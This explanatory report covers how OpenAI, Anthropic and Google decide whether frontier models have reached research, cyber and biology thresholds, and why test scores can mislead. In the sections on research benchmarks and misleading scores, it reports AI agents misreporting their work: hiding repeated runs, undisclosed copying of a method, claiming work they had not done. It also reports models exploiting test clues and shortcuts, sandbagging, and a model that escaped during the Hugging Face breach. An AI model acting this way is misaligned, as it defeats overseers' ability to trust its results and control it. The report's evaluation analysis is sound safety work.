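Three kinds of evidence help show whether a model has reached a research threshold. Benchmark tasks, which have a fixed goal and scoring method, test whether it can do particular parts of the work. Open-ended research tests whether it can combine those parts to produce a worthwhile finding. Measurements of how fast a laboratory's research is progressing come closest to what the acceleration thresholds describe, but research also speeds up when a company hires people or buys chips. In 2026, models did well on many benchmark tasks and poorly on open-ended research, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported large increases in their researchers' output.

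### Five tests of self-improvement

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the five self-improvement tests it introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests replaced two older ones, one that was becoming too easy and another that turned out to contain unsolvable problems.

| Test | What the agent does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and fixes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
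| KernelGen 1P | Writes kernels, small programs that run directly on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware | Correct results and shorter running time |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model on one chip | Share of the original training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves a small existing model through further training, in five hours on one chip | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and its makers' finished version |
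| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to a researcher's daily work. Experienced OpenAI researchers needed hours or days to fix each bug. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it mostly requires searching through a lot of information rather than building anything new. In six of the tasks, the model must discover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without any hint of what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 88%.

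The NanoGPT score is the percentage of training time saved, so 0% means no speedup and 100% would mean training a model instantly. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original code. Large gains beyond that add less to the score, since going from ten to twenty times as fast raises it only from 90% to 95%. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small model does not demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the frontier.

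PostTrainBench Lite combines three small models with four target tests, for 12 tasks. The score is the share of the gap between a raw model and its makers' finished version that the agent closes. For example, if the raw model scores 20 on a target test, the finished version scores 70 and the agent's version scores 55, the agent has closed 70% of the gap. OpenAI caps the score at 100%, so an agent that far outdid the makers would get the same score as one that matched them.

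MLE-Bench Revised has a different weakness. OpenAI generates the reference solutions with a setup that uses extra computing power on each problem, then ranks the model's ordinary attempts against them. The score therefore does not measure how the model compares with a human engineer, which is what the High threshold is based on.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra below High

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High in self-improvement. In its written explanation, OpenAI compares only the debugging score with a cut-off. That score was below an "indicative threshold" for High, whose value the text does not give.

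How close Astra came depends on the missing cut-off. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so Astra missed by one bug if the cut-off was 80% and by seven if it was 95%.

OpenAI is more open about how it rates biological capability in the same document. It sets the cut-off for a virology test at 31% because an expert at the 80th percentile scored about that. Astra passed three of the four biological cut-offs for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. For self-improvement, OpenAI gives no rule for combining the five results, so outsiders cannot tell whether solving a few more bugs would have changed Astra's self-improvement rating.

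OpenAI's explanation is that its models still solve only some of the difficult bugs. That is true, but a mid-career engineer might not solve all 41 either. The people who fixed them were experienced researchers who had presumably worked on the affected experiments. Testing engineers new to the projects on the same bugs would provide a human score to compare with the 78%.

### Choosing which experiments to run

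*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can plan experiments themselves, whereas debugging and kernel writing test whether they can carry out someone else's plan. The model describes an experiment, a separate programming agent writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The programming agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores depend on the model's choice of experiments, not its coding skill.

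The benchmark's eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and had at least two attempt each task with the same programmer and budget. They used the best attempt as the standard. They measure efficiency by the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient.

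Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, with scores doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration.

The results are still striking because experiments use scarce chips, and a researcher who needs half as many hours to learn the same thing has in effect doubled their supply of chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to score. The human experts also could not use AI to plan their experiments, as researchers at a leading company can.

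Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of smaller decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 51%. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

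### Attempts to invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an evaluation by Epoch AI that requires a new idea as well as good experiments. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

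Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous assessment, but slowed training. At similar training times, and without the gains that broke the rules, it achieved 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance alone moves each run's score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

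By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so some of the difficulty lay in making the idea work, not just in coming up with it.

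### Attempts to answer an open question

In Epoch's test, the agent could still tell from a number whether it was succeeding. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a number. It used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has processed before.

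An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional chip time for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen.

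The agents' early hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them too soon, after testing them on small or artificial data sets. Small tests often show no effect even when the idea is good. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

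Over many rounds of revision, a reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a badly chosen scaffold is a less likely explanation. However, the sample is only two questions, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

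An earlier success at peer review does little to offset this. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues note that the system's developers entered three papers and one passed, whereas about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted.

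### Why models can beat experts and still fail

The results fit together once one looks at what each agent had to decide and whom it had to beat.

| Study | Agent's goal | Human standard | Main models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Raise the score on a set problem | Best expert attempt on the same budget | Opus 5.5, the best of 20 | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a method that raises a score | A successful published invention | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | 15% of the gain at best |
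| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question | A leading conference's standard | Opus 4.8 | Two rejections |

The two studies compare models with very different human standards. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had 40 hours of chip time, while Epoch's standard was SDPO, a human invention picked because it had worked. Many human projects fail, so a typical researcher given Epoch's task might have achieved far less than SDPO's full gain. Epoch's result shows that the models could not match a good human invention, but not that they were worse than the average researcher.

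The goals also differ. An agent with a score can try something, check the number and try again. On an open question, it has to decide what evidence would settle the matter and when to give up on an approach, and Opus 4.8 got those decisions wrong. Anthropic reports a case that fits this pattern, in which agents worked on how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between poor and perfect supervision that they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and the measure, and the winning approach did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

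Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that failed. If efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, a model released six months later could do noticeably better and may not fail. The failures are evidence about mid-2026 models, and nobody has yet repeated either open-ended test with a later model that had not seen the answer.

A further obstacle to automation is that people have to check the work. The largest sample comes from *Into the Unknown* (2026), in which nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on open problems, mostly in the natural sciences. None met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that its own records contradicted. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misrepresentation in their two papers, so the problem varies with the task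 or the model.

The time researchers spend checking AI's work limits how much time it can save them. Suppose a project would take a researcher 40 hours, an agent can do it alone, and checking the result takes 10 hours. The researcher can then check four projects in the time it would take to do one. If only one in four passes the check, the agent saves no time.

### How fast the laboratories say they are moving

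Google's framework allows the company to use its own rate of progress as evidence about its research thresholds. OpenAI published figures of this kind in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Anthropic did so in its June post.

| Company and measure | Figure | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Writing code is only part of research |
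| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Anthropic: research staff's estimate of their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130) | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| OpenAI: agents' working time compared with researchers', mid-August 2026 | 3.1 to 1 | Counts all the time agents run, useful or not |
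| OpenAI: experiments per active experimenter, August 2026 | Highest since records began in January 2025 | OpenAI also had much more computing power |

OpenAI's ratio counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday, so 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher who works a normal day. Before June, agents' total running time was below people's total working time.

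Anthropic's figures differ because they measure different things. Code takes little effort to produce when Claude writes it, so engineers produce more of it, including code that nobody would have paid a person to write. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, but without Claude the work would probably have stayed undone. Counting it as four years of saved labour would exaggerate the gain. The survey avoids part of this problem because it covered projects that people would have worked on anyway, which may be why its figure is half the size. Anthropic thinks even that figure is somewhat too high.

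Neither company claims that progress has sped up by as much as output. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will remain limited. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. By the speed-up formula, quadrupling output would make research 2.5 times as fast if it applied to 80% of the work, but only 1.6 times as fast if it applied to half. The same survey answer could therefore correspond to a speed-up above or below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

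OpenAI also classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's division of AI research into more than sixty tasks. Between January and August, agents took on more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the text they produced. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge results, and with a similar description in the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November. But the share of text is weak evidence by itself. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it.

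OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident sharply cut the computing power going to reinforcement learning, so a measurement of the company's progress over that summer would also mix any help from AI with the slowdown from the pauses.

### What the companies concluded

Claude Mythos Preview was better than the earlier trend predicted, so Anthropic had to decide what had caused the acceleration. It attributed the extra gain to causes other than AI doing research, and judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold. It relied mainly on its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Some early reports of large gains from the model had also not held up.

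In September, OpenAI concluded from task scores that Astra did not meet its High threshold, which requires only that a model be as useful as a good assistant. Anthropic relied mostly on judgement about daily use to conclude that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers and had not dramatically accelerated progress. Because the criteria differ, the two verdicts do not show that the models were equally capable.

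The failures on open questions support Anthropic's verdict more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's High level is about the work of an assistant engineer, who can leave it to the researcher to choose the research question and recognise dead ends. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at those two tasks but completed the engineering.

### Was Astra below High?

OpenAI's standard is whether a model is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. This could mean that the model is as skilled as such an engineer, or that its total effect is as large as those assistants' would be.

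If the High threshold is a test of skill, the model has to do what a mid-career engineer could do, and the rating of below High is reasonable. Astra left nine of the 41 bugs unsolved. In OpenAI's records for the six months before its September post, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI also describes its system as an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction, and an intern ranks well below a mid-career engineer. The interventions are the weakest evidence for the rating, since a human engineer would also ask a colleague for help during a day's work.

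If the test is read as measuring total effect, the model can make up for weaker skill with volume. If a day of agent time is about a third as useful as an engineer's day, 3.1 agent days are about as useful as one engineer's day. That estimate does not seem too high for agents that can fix most of the bugs in OpenAI's test. The figures also date from mid-August, when OpenAI was restricting Astra's use, so they probably reflect mostly weaker models.

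However, 3.1 is an average, and the threshold applies to every researcher. By mid-August the median researcher was using a little over $600 of agent work a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. A small group of heavy users could account for much of the total, leaving most researchers with far less than a full-time assistant. Some agent time also produces nothing, or produces work that somebody has to redo.

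The wording favours the second reading, because it refers to impact. On that reading, OpenAI's five tests could not show whether Astra reaches High, because they measure what it can do alone and not how much it helps the people working with it. OpenAI published figures on researchers' use of agents three days after the rating, but did not compare them with the threshold. The rating of below High may still be correct, but the published evidence does not establish it.

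OpenAI could test the claim directly by randomly assigning similar projects to researchers with Astra, researchers with only 2024 tools, and researchers with 2024 tools and a human engineer. If the projects with Astra advanced as quickly as those with an engineer, the model would have reached High, regardless of its score on the bugs. A High rating would have changed little for Astra, because it mainly requires strong security, and OpenAI had already tightened security over cyber concerns. But rating a model High too late would leave less time to prepare for Critical.

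## Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI began its rating of Astra's research ability with a test score, which fell below a cut-off. Developers usually begin with scores in other domains too, but no test measures severe harm directly. They therefore have to decide how far to trust a score, what else to examine, and whether to treat a threshold as reached when the evidence is unclear.

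### From a score to a verdict

Google and OpenAI follow similar steps under different names.

| Step | Google (version 3.1) | OpenAI (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | Early warning evaluations, aimed at the specific threats the company has modelled | Scalable evaluations, automated tests of abilities that approximate the threshold |
| Trigger | An alert threshold, slightly below the critical level | An indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level |
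| Closer assessment | Analysis of how near the model is to the level, with internal and outside experts as needed | "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations |
| Decision | The "appropriate governance function" | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership decides |

After an alert, the closer assessment leads to a response plan that usually includes safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense when the test is much easier than the dangerous activity it represents, but it also means Google can clear an alert without any change to the model.

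At OpenAI, staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though OpenAI's board can reverse it. Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the body that decides. The GovAI member's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls Google's governance section "thin".

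Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a case that went through all these steps. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set of cyber tests, which put it above the alert threshold; the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Each challenge covered a single difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google then tested the model on 13 new challenges that simulated complete multi-stage attacks, and it finished none. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the same outcome for the next version, which had stronger cyber skills.

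A score of zero out of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that could complete one in five such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Google's critical level also concerns uplift, and a criminal can take over wherever the model gets stuck, so a model could help a great deal without finishing any attack alone. Google tried to allow for this by studying more than ten major past attacks. For each attack, it asked one or two experts what every stage had cost, estimated how much of the stage AI could automate, and used the results to interpret the scores.

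### The safety buffer

Models improve between rounds of testing, so an alert threshold has to be set below the critical level, leaving a gap called the safety buffer. In 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted to be confident that a model would trigger the alert before it came within one testing interval of a critical level.

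Effective compute combines model size, training data, algorithmic progress and computing power in one measure. It relies on scaling laws, formulas that relate these inputs to performance. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Google estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual approximation that training computation is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. If both grow by the same factor, that factor is the square root of six, or about 2.4.

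If a score grows at a steady rate, the highest safe position for the alert is

*alert score = threshold score × 2^(−time between tests / doubling time)*

If a model's score doubles every four months and tests take place every three months, the score can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests. The alert must therefore be set at 1/1.68, or about 59%, of the threshold score. If the threshold is 100 points, a model that scores 58 does not trigger the alert, but it will score only about 98 at the next test, which will trigger the alert before the model reaches the threshold. If the score doubles every two months, it can grow 2.8-fold between tests, and the alert must be set at about 35% of the threshold.

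| Time between tests | Score doubles every four months | Score doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 84% | 71% |
| Three months | 59% | 35% |
| Six months | 35% | 13% |

The developer also needs time to respond. If building safeguards takes two months, the buffer has to cover five months instead of three, and the alert level in the four-month example drops from 59% to 42%. But if the alert level is very low, many harmless models will trigger it, and each will need a closer assessment.

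Scores often jump instead of growing steadily. On OpenAI's test of software like that in its internal systems, Astra broke into ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol only one. A buffer sized for a doubling would have been far too small. Doubling also fits percentage scores poorly, because they cannot double once they pass 50%, yet they can rise from half to nearly 100% in one generation, as Gemini's did. A developer would be safer basing its buffer on the largest plausible jump between tested versions than on the average trend.

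Google has since dropped the fixed intervals. In February 2025, it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in ability. Since September 2025, it has tied its assessment to a new frontier model's first release outside the company. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have changed substantially. Google can still test more often, or move its alerts, if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate, but outsiders can no longer compare the buffer with a stated testing interval. Testing before release also suits the risk of misuse by customers better than the risks from ML research, because a company may rely on a model internally for months before releasing it.

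OpenAI needs less of a buffer for its High threshold because it tests every covered model before deployment, which is when most of the High safeguards are required. The Critical threshold already applies during development, so a test just before release would come too late. OpenAI can therefore test an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous by then.

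### Two burdens of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the verdict depends on what the developer has to prove. A developer using a proof standard adds safeguards only if the evidence shows that the model has reached the level, while one using a rule-out standard adds them unless the evidence shows that the model has not.

In this invented example, the threshold is a score of 80 and the test has a margin of error of seven points.

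| Measured score | Plausible range | Proof standard | Rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53–67 | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 75 | 68–82 | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| 85 | 78–92 | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| 90 | 83–97 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The two standards differ only for borderline scores. At 85, the proof standard requires no action even though the best estimate is above the threshold. An imprecise test widens the plausible range, which makes it harder both to prove that a model is dangerous and to rule it out. A developer eager to release a model therefore benefits from imprecise tests under the proof standard and from precise ones under the rule-out standard.

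Which standard is better depends on the cost of each mistake. If safeguards work perfectly, it is worth adding them when

*probability that the model has reached the level > N / (N + M)*

where *N* is the cost of needless safeguards and *M* is the cost of leaving out necessary ones. If leaving them out is 19 times as costly, the developer should act once the probability passes 5%. Waiting until it is 95% sure would make sense only if needless safeguards were 19 times as costly as missing ones. For harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, that is very hard to defend.

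Developers moved towards the rule-out standard in 2025 and 2026. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a summary of the 2025 policies, Anthropic set extra conditions for deploying any model that was not "sufficiently below" a threshold. If Anthropic could not implement the safeguards immediately, it was supposed to delay deployment.

By November 2025, Google had a formal label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level), and treated any model with that label as needing safeguards. Its decisions include a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could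 not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. More than three weeks later, it said that the model had reached that level.

Developers have only partly moved to treating a threshold as reached when they cannot rule it out. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might eventually overturn that rating. In the same document, it rated Astra below High in self-improvement without saying that it could rule High out. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google accepts the risk from a model if its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no level, which may or may not require ruling every level out. Neither company says how much doubt it will accept. A developer might be unable to rule out a 1% chance or a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold, but the two call for very different responses.

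A decision to rule out a threshold can also change when the assessment method changes. Deep Think had set off Google's alert for weapons of mass destruction, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it did about as well on a virology test and better on a set of biology questions. Between the two assessments, Google had begun to assess the extra harm a model might cause in the real world instead of focusing mainly on capability. Google kept its safeguards and considers the new method better calibrated, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the method is more accurate or only more lenient.

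### What makes a score mislead

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, and too little of it makes a model look weaker than an attacker would find it. A limit on the number of turns, for example, roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on recent browser flaws. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and makes between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. An agent with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% with 200.

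Evaluators can avoid underestimating a model by testing it with the tools and settings a determined attacker would use. OpenAI plans to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it intends to release the weights, it may also need to fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

Refusals can also hide ability. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% cut-off. OpenAI then counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, which raised the score to 90%. These percentages imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and six mistakes. Excluding the 16 would give a score of 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities for OpenAI, excludes refusals in its scoring, which is equivalent to assuming that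 the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit, but it also makes a model look more capable the more it refuses. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of Astra's scores to safety training that made it refuse more often. It is better to test a version that has not been trained to refuse, as OpenAI did for its Critical-level biology tests, although that version does not always score higher. On one test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher figure.

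Contamination inflates scores when a model has seen the questions or answers in training. This may partly explain why Astra got a perfect score on older browser flaws but at most 39% on flaws published after its knowledge cutoff. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using new or unpublished material. For its newest biology tests, OpenAI uses unpublished experimental results from its scientific collaborators.

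A model can also find clues to the answers while taking a test. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of a model worked out that only one was correct, because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true". If the model must name exactly the right set, a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time without that clue and 20% of the time with it. A model with no biological skill could therefore get most of the way to the 30% cut-off by guessing with the clue. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because of this flaw.

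A test is saturated when the leading models already score close to the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard challenges, so even a far stronger model could solve only one more. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a cut-off, but not by how much, and it cannot rule out that the model has reached a higher level. Two of the three biology tests on which Astra passed the cut-off for High may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Developers need harder tests ready before the old ones stop being useful, which is why Google began work on its 13 new challenges.

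A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. A developer that suspects sandbagging needs either a testing method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A failed test may only mean that the testers stopped too soon, which is one reason to treat a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours, so Astra would have failed under a 24-hour limit. People also keep improving scaffolds, as OpenAI points out, so the same model may be able to do more a year after the test.

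However, a score is a lower bound on a model's ability, not on its danger. Google's multiple-choice questions on weapons cover knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't enough to cause harm. If the testers have elicited the model well, a low score means it probably can't help an attacker much. A high score is less informative, because a model with the knowledge may still not enable anyone to build a weapon.

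Trials with people come closer to measuring the danger. In one randomised trial, novices did laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with language models and others with only the internet. Google considered the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but the trial had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such trials take long enough that a developer may have a newer model ready before the results are available.

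### Where expert judgement enters

Experts influence the verdict on a model before testing begins by helping to choose the cut-off score. OpenAI set preliminary cut-offs for three of its new biology tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult. For another test, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell will assemble, it chose a cut-off of 0.600, also with expert advice. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so both fell short but would have passed with a cut-off of 0.500.

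Experts also decide what counts as success. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records of those two attempts and counted both as successes. They concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, since the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Without those two, the score would have been nine out of 12.

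Finally, developers have to weigh conflicting results. Astra passed every High-level biology test except one, which involves correcting faulty laboratory procedures. It scored 45% on that test even after the adjustment for refusals, below the 54% cut-off. OpenAI calls its overall decision a holistic judgement, and Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

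Evidence from outside the tests can matter as much as the scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses ML research holistically as well as against the critical levels. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Some judgement is unavoidable, because a rule based on scores alone would ignore refusals, shortcuts and leaked clues that the testers knew about. But a company keen to release a model may find reasons to discount an inconvenient score. Choosing the cut-off before seeing the result makes this harder, and OpenAI's framework requires it for its automated tests. Publishing the cut-off, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology tests, also lets outsiders check the decision.

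## Why thresholds are hard to set

The argument for capability thresholds has five premises:

1. Severe harm requires abilities that a developer can identify.
2. The developer can describe those abilities before any model has them.
3. The description can stay fixed while models improve.
4. The response can be proportionate to the danger.
5. The developer will judge its own models fairly.

Thresholds can still be useful if some of these assumptions are only roughly true. The last assumption matters most, because a company that judges itself unfairly can exploit weaknesses in all the others.

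### Identifiable abilities and arbitrary lines

Koessler and colleagues point out that severe harm depends on what a model can do, how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. A developer can see only part of this. It knows its models and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

It still makes sense to test a model's ability. If a model can't supply what attackers lack, it adds little to the danger, however many attackers there are. Testers can also measure ability before release, when nobody yet knows who will use the model.

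Ability often grows smoothly, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. If each new version of a model is five percentage points more likely than the last to complete a certain attack, and the developer sets its threshold at 50%, the version at 45% is nearly as dangerous as the version at 50%, but only the second gets new safeguards.

When ability grows smoothly, the exact placement of a threshold is most arbitrary, but a small error also does the least harm. A threshold of 55% would expose people to a slightly more dangerous model for one extra version. The harm is much greater when ability jumps, because a model can go from well below the threshold to well above it between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

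Thresholds are also harder to set when crossing them has larger consequences. Nobody has much reason to argue over one percentage point if crossing the threshold only means a few extra checks, but that point could be worth billions of dollars to a company that would have to halt development, as at OpenAI's Critical level.

### Describing an ability before it exists

Precise wording quickly becomes outdated, but developers can interpret vague wording to allow whatever they want to do. Google has had both problems with its cyber threshold. The threshold used to be a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, which was testable but missed some dangerous models. Google replaced it with "expected harm", which covers more but leaves much more to judgement.

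In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Instead, it asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need.

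Developers can also fail to foresee what a model will do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. Wording the threshold differently would not have helped much, because a safeguard tied to an ability does not start until the developer recognises that ability.

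One option is to keep the threshold general and put the details in tests that the developer can update. For example, the threshold could be the ability to break into a well-defended company, while a separate document lists this year's target systems and the score that counts as success. The threshold would then last longer, and outsiders would still have something definite to check.

This arrangement is weak because whoever updates the tests controls the threshold in practice. If a developer raises the passing score from 60 to 80, a model that scores 70 no longer crosses the threshold, even though the threshold's wording is the same. Anthropic's policy page links to a marked-up comparison for each recent version, and developers would need to publish changes to tests and cut-offs in the same way.

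### Have developers moved the line?

A developer whose model is approaching a threshold has a motive to rewrite that threshold. Developers have both loosened and tightened their thresholds. The table lists some of the changes that went beyond rewording a level, with the developers' stated reasons.

| Change | Direction | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three | Looser | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
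| Anthropic, October 2024: new threshold for AI research | Tighter | Fast progress could outpace its ability to assess risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer tracked | Looser | The risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were the likelier danger |
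| Anthropic, February 2026: strictest safeguards become recommendations to the industry | Looser | One company acting alone cannot keep the overall risk low |
| Google, April 2026: stronger security against misuse, and new tracked levels | Tighter | Significant risks may appear before severe ones |
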